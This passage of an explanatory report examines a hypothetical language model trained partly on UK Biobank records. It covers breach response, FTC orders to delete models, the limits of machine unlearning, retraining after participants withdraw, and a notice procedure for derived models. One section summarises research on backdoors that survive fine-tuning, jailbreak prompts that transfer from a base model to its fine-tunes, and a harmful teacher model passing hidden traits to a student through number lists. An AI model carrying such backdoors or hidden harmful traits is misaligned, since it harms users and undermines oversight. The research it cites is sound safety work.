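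UK Biobank accepted all nine of the Oversight Committee's recommendations. It promised to tell its board about incidents within 24 hours, prepare to contact every participant on the same day, commission an outside security review, and re-examine its access procedures and the level of risk it accepts. It also agreed to set up a team to look for leaked data, remove old downloads, check everything that leaves the platform, and commission research on how easily someone could identify participants.

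The reopening has been slower than researchers hoped. In *UKB-RAP*, UK Biobank's chief executive, Collins (2026), announced a phased reopening from September, with no downloads of results at first, manual checks later in the year and automated checks by early 2027. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that the platform was still closed on 22 October, when Collins said that an independent security company had approved it but that UK Biobank was waiting for permission from the government and the bodies that control health data. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) advertises a 16 December briefing for researchers on the staged reopening.

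Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue from this case that custodians should keep overseeing data after granting access, in proportion to the risk. UK Biobank can do this because its data now stays mostly on one platform, which it could close within hours. The university has no such control over published weights.

### Orders to delete a model

A regulator may decide that a developer should never have used certain data. In such cases, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, has required companies to delete both the data and the models they made with it.

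| Order | What the FTC alleged | What the company had to delete | Effect on other holders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everalbum (2021) | The photo-storage company misled customers about facial recognition and kept photos after people closed their accounts | The photos of people who had left, facial data used without consent, and models developed with customers' photos | None required |
| WW and Kurbo (2022) | A weight-loss app collected children's data without proper parental consent | The data and any models or algorithms developed with it | None required |
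| Rite Aid (2023) | The pharmacy chain's facial recognition wrongly identified customers as shoplifters | The images and any data, models or algorithms derived from them | Rite Aid had to tell outside recipients to delete their copies and ask for written confirmation |

The orders cover models developed even partly with the data. If a company had made A, similar wording could require it to delete the whole model, even though the biobank records supplied only about 0.004% of the training text. Models fine-tuned from A would probably have to be deleted too, and the phrase "derived in whole or in part" might also cover S.

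However, the orders apply mainly to the company accused of wrongdoing. Everalbum had used customers' photos to develop facial recognition for business clients, but the FTC did not require it to recall anything from them. Rite Aid's order comes closest to following a model's lineage, but it made Rite Aid responsible for contacting recipients, who were not parties to the order. All three cases settled, so no court had to decide how far down a chain such an order can go. The FTC also generally has no power over non-profit universities, so it might be unable to order an American university to delete A.

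Deletion is a sensible penalty when a company has profited from data it obtained by deception, because otherwise the company would keep the benefit. It makes less sense when a university has misunderstood a consent form, and, like NIH's destruction rule, it can make published results harder to check. A better order would require the university to withdraw A and replace it with a version trained without the records.

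### Whether a model can forget

Machine unlearning tries to make a trained model behave as if it had never seen certain data, without retraining it from scratch. The most reliable method must be set up before training. In *Machine Unlearning* (2021), Bourtoule and colleagues divided the training data into parts, trained a separate model on each part and combined the models' answers. To remove one person's data, they only had to retrain the model that had seen it. This is impractical for most language models, whose developers train a single model on everything.

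Other methods adjust the finished weights, for instance by training the model to make the unwanted text less likely. Shi and colleagues tested eight of these methods in *MUSE* (2024) on models with 7 billion parameters, the same size as A. Most methods stopped the models from repeating the text word for word, but only one avoided severe privacy leakage. With the other seven, an attacker could still work out what the developers had tried to remove. The methods also made the models worse at other tasks and worked poorly when removal requests were repeated.

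The apparently forgotten information can return when someone modifies the model. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues tested unlearning methods designed to preserve a model's other abilities. After unlearning, the models retained an average of 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose, but this rose to 83% when they were compressed to 4 bits. Unlearning had changed the weights so little that rounding often returned them to their old values. This is a serious problem for A because compression is one of the first things people do with a public model.

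Fine-tuning can have a similar effect. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024), Deeb and Roger retrained unlearned models on some of the facts that had supposedly been removed. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on removed facts that were not in the new training data. If A refused to repeat a patient's record in a test, that would therefore be weak evidence that the record was gone.

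Distillation gives better results. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025), Lee and colleagues applied unlearning to a model and then trained a fresh one on its outputs. The fresh model resisted attempts to restore the forgotten abilities about as well as a model trained from scratch without the unwanted data, using 60 to 80% of the compute. A model trained on another's outputs is unlikely to learn information that those outputs no longer reveal. This is encouraging for S, though the experiments tested broad abilities such as arithmetic, not traces of individual patients.

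### One participant leaves

About 2,000 of UK Biobank's 500,000 participants have fully withdrawn since recruitment. At the same rate, about 120 of the 30,000 people whose records helped train A would withdraw over nearly two decades, or six or seven a year.

UK Biobank's research platform has a timetable for removing the data of participants who withdraw. DNAnexus' *Updating Projects for Participant Withdrawal* explains that the platform notifies a project's administrators, who have 90 days to replace the affected files. If they don't, the platform removes the files automatically. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* set 1 April 2026 as the start of enforcement, after six months of voluntary updating. The procedure covers the files and databases supplied to researchers, so a model already trained on them would not change.

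The university could follow the same timetable by retraining A every three months without the people who had left. This is affordable only if it saved a copy of A before adding the records. At 10,000 tokens per record, and with the same rented chip as before, repeating that final stage would take:

30,000 records × 10,000 tokens = 300 million tokens

6 × 7 billion × 300 million ≈ 1.3×10^19 operations ≈ 9 hours ≈ $18

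Even if the university mixed in ten times as much other text to preserve A's earlier training, the cost would stay below $200. Without a saved copy, each update would cost about $400,000, which would be absurd for one or two people.

A new version of A would not change its descendants. Repeating C's fine-tuning would cost less than $60 and the hobbyist could redo the merge in minutes, but firm B would have to spend about $160,000 to repeat its continued training. The company selling S would need to generate text with the new M and retrain S on it. One person's record was about a billionth of A's training text, so the new S would probably behave almost exactly like the old one.

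If one person withdraws, the university should update A and ask C to use the new version at its next release. It should not ask the company to rebuild S unless tests show that S can reveal something about that person. But if a regulator found that the university had never had permission to use any of the 30,000 records, everyone selling a descendant of A should move to a version built without them, because the objection would be to using the records at all, not only to what the weights reveal.

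### Flaws that pass to derivatives

Fine-tuning keeps most of what a model has learned, including its faults. In *BadNets* (2017), Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg hid a backdoor in a model that recognised American road signs in images. A backdoor is a fault that appears only when the input contains a particular signal. After they retrained the model on Swedish signs, the signal still reduced its accuracy by an average of 25 percentage points, and someone using the Swedish version would have had no reason to suspect the American data.

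Language models can also inherit weaknesses to adversarial prompts, which people craft to make a model ignore its safety training. *One Leak Away* (2025) warns that publishing a base model increases this risk for models fine-tuned from it, even when outsiders can't inspect the fine-tuned weights. Such warnings are based on the finding, described by Ogawa and colleagues, that prompts developed on a base model work better on its descendants than prompts developed on unrelated models do. An attacker could therefore use the public copy of A to prepare an attack on C's hospital tool.

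A fine-tuned model may not inherit a weakness from its base model. *Snare* (2026) found that attack prompts developed on base models from three families failed once the models had adapters. *Snare* presents a defence against this kind of attack, so ordinary adapters may offer much less protection. C should test its own model for any weakness found in A, whatever the result for other fine-tunes.

Hidden traits can also pass through distillation. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists containing only numbers, then trained a second copy of the original model on the lists. The copy named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, compared with 12% before training.

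In another experiment, the teacher was a model that had become generally harmful after training on insecure code. The researchers removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, from the lists of numbers it generated. A copy trained on the remaining numbers still gave harmful answers to neutral questions nearly 10% of the time. The original model never did so, and copies trained on an ordinary model's numbers did so less than 1% of the time. Checking the training text for harmful content would not have caught the problem.

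The effect generally disappeared when the teacher and student started from different base models. S is smaller than M and began with its own weights, so it should not pick up M's hidden traits this way. The risk would be greater if the company had started S from a copy of A. S can still learn errors that appear openly in M's text, such as a wrong drug dose.

Someone who finds a flaw in model C should also check its ancestor A, because B may have inherited the same flaw from A. Knowing a model's ancestors can also help with the repair. Ogawa and colleagues cite a method for detecting backdoors that works less well without the base model's weights.

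### A notice procedure for A

Suppose a researcher privately shows the university that certain prompts make A reproduce parts of participants' records. The university should confirm the result, stop offering A for download and tell the biobank within a day. It then has to find A's descendants.

To find models built from A, the university can start with the people who registered to download it, then search Hugging Face for models that name A as their parent. Only about three in ten public models have a recorded parent, so the university should also ask Hugging Face to compare the weights of models with the same design. It can send a warning on weaker evidence than it would need for an accusation, because an unnecessary test is a small burden for an innocent developer.

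The first warning should go privately to the platforms and the developers of known descendants. It should give the hash of the affected files, describe the danger, offer to test the developers' models and explain where to get a safe replacement. It should leave out the prompts that reveal the records. Each developer should pass the warning on to anyone who took a model from them.

A public notice should follow soon, since the company selling S can't receive a private one. The biobank should contact its participants on the same day. UK Biobank announced its breach on 23 April but did not send the last letters until 7 May, and it found that the timing was the main cause of participants' dissatisfaction. People who first heard the news from the media were especially upset.

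The university should set a deadline for developers to act. Ninety days is reasonable for one person's withdrawal but too long for a model that is exposing records. The university might give developers seven days to stop distributing affected weights and 30 days to replace them in products. If a fault could injure patients, C should switch off the hospital tool at once and let staff write the letters themselves.

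When the deadline passes, Hugging Face and other platforms should disable downloads of any affected model whose developer has not replied. They should also look for renamed and compressed copies. In December 2023, Stanford researchers reported that LAION's image dataset contained links to child sexual abuse material. LAION took the dataset down and released a cleaned version in August 2024. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which was trained on the old dataset, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it that same month. Other users then re-uploaded copies to the site.

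Each developer should confirm the replacement by sending the new model's hash, and the university or the biobank should test a sample of the replacement models for the leak. The university should treat silence as a failure to comply. UK Biobank asked institutions to confirm deletion but for years let many of them go without replying, which left it with about 700 unanswered cases.

| Model | How the university reaches its holder | What the holder should do | What the university can do if the holder refuses |
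|---|---|---|---|
| A | Through platforms and registered users | Delete it and download the replacement | Ask platforms to remove public copies |
| B | Directly, if firm B registered | Test it, then withdraw or retrain it if it leaks | Enforce the licence, or complain to a data protection regulator |
| C | Directly, if start-up C registered | Repeat the fine-tuning on the new A and update the hospital tool | Enforce the licence and warn the hospital |
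| M | Through C or Hugging Face, if either knows of it | Redo the merge with the new C, or delete M | Ask Hugging Face to remove it |
| S | Probably only through a public notice | Test S and replace it if it leaks | Tell a regulator or the company's customers, if anyone can identify the company |

The university cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Someone with A on a laptop can keep using it offline, even if every public copy disappears. Cloud providers could refuse to run a withdrawn model, but few users of A need a cloud provider to run it.

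Customers have more power over commercial products. A hospital can refuse to use C's tool until it sees a test result, and can write that condition into the purchase contract.

Software could warn people the university will never find. Programs that run models could check each file's hash against a public list of withdrawn models, much as web browsers warn about dangerous sites. The hobbyist would then learn of the problem the next time they opened A or C. But someone would have to add every compressed or merged version to the list separately, and users could ignore the warning or switch it off. S would appear on the list only if the company reported it.
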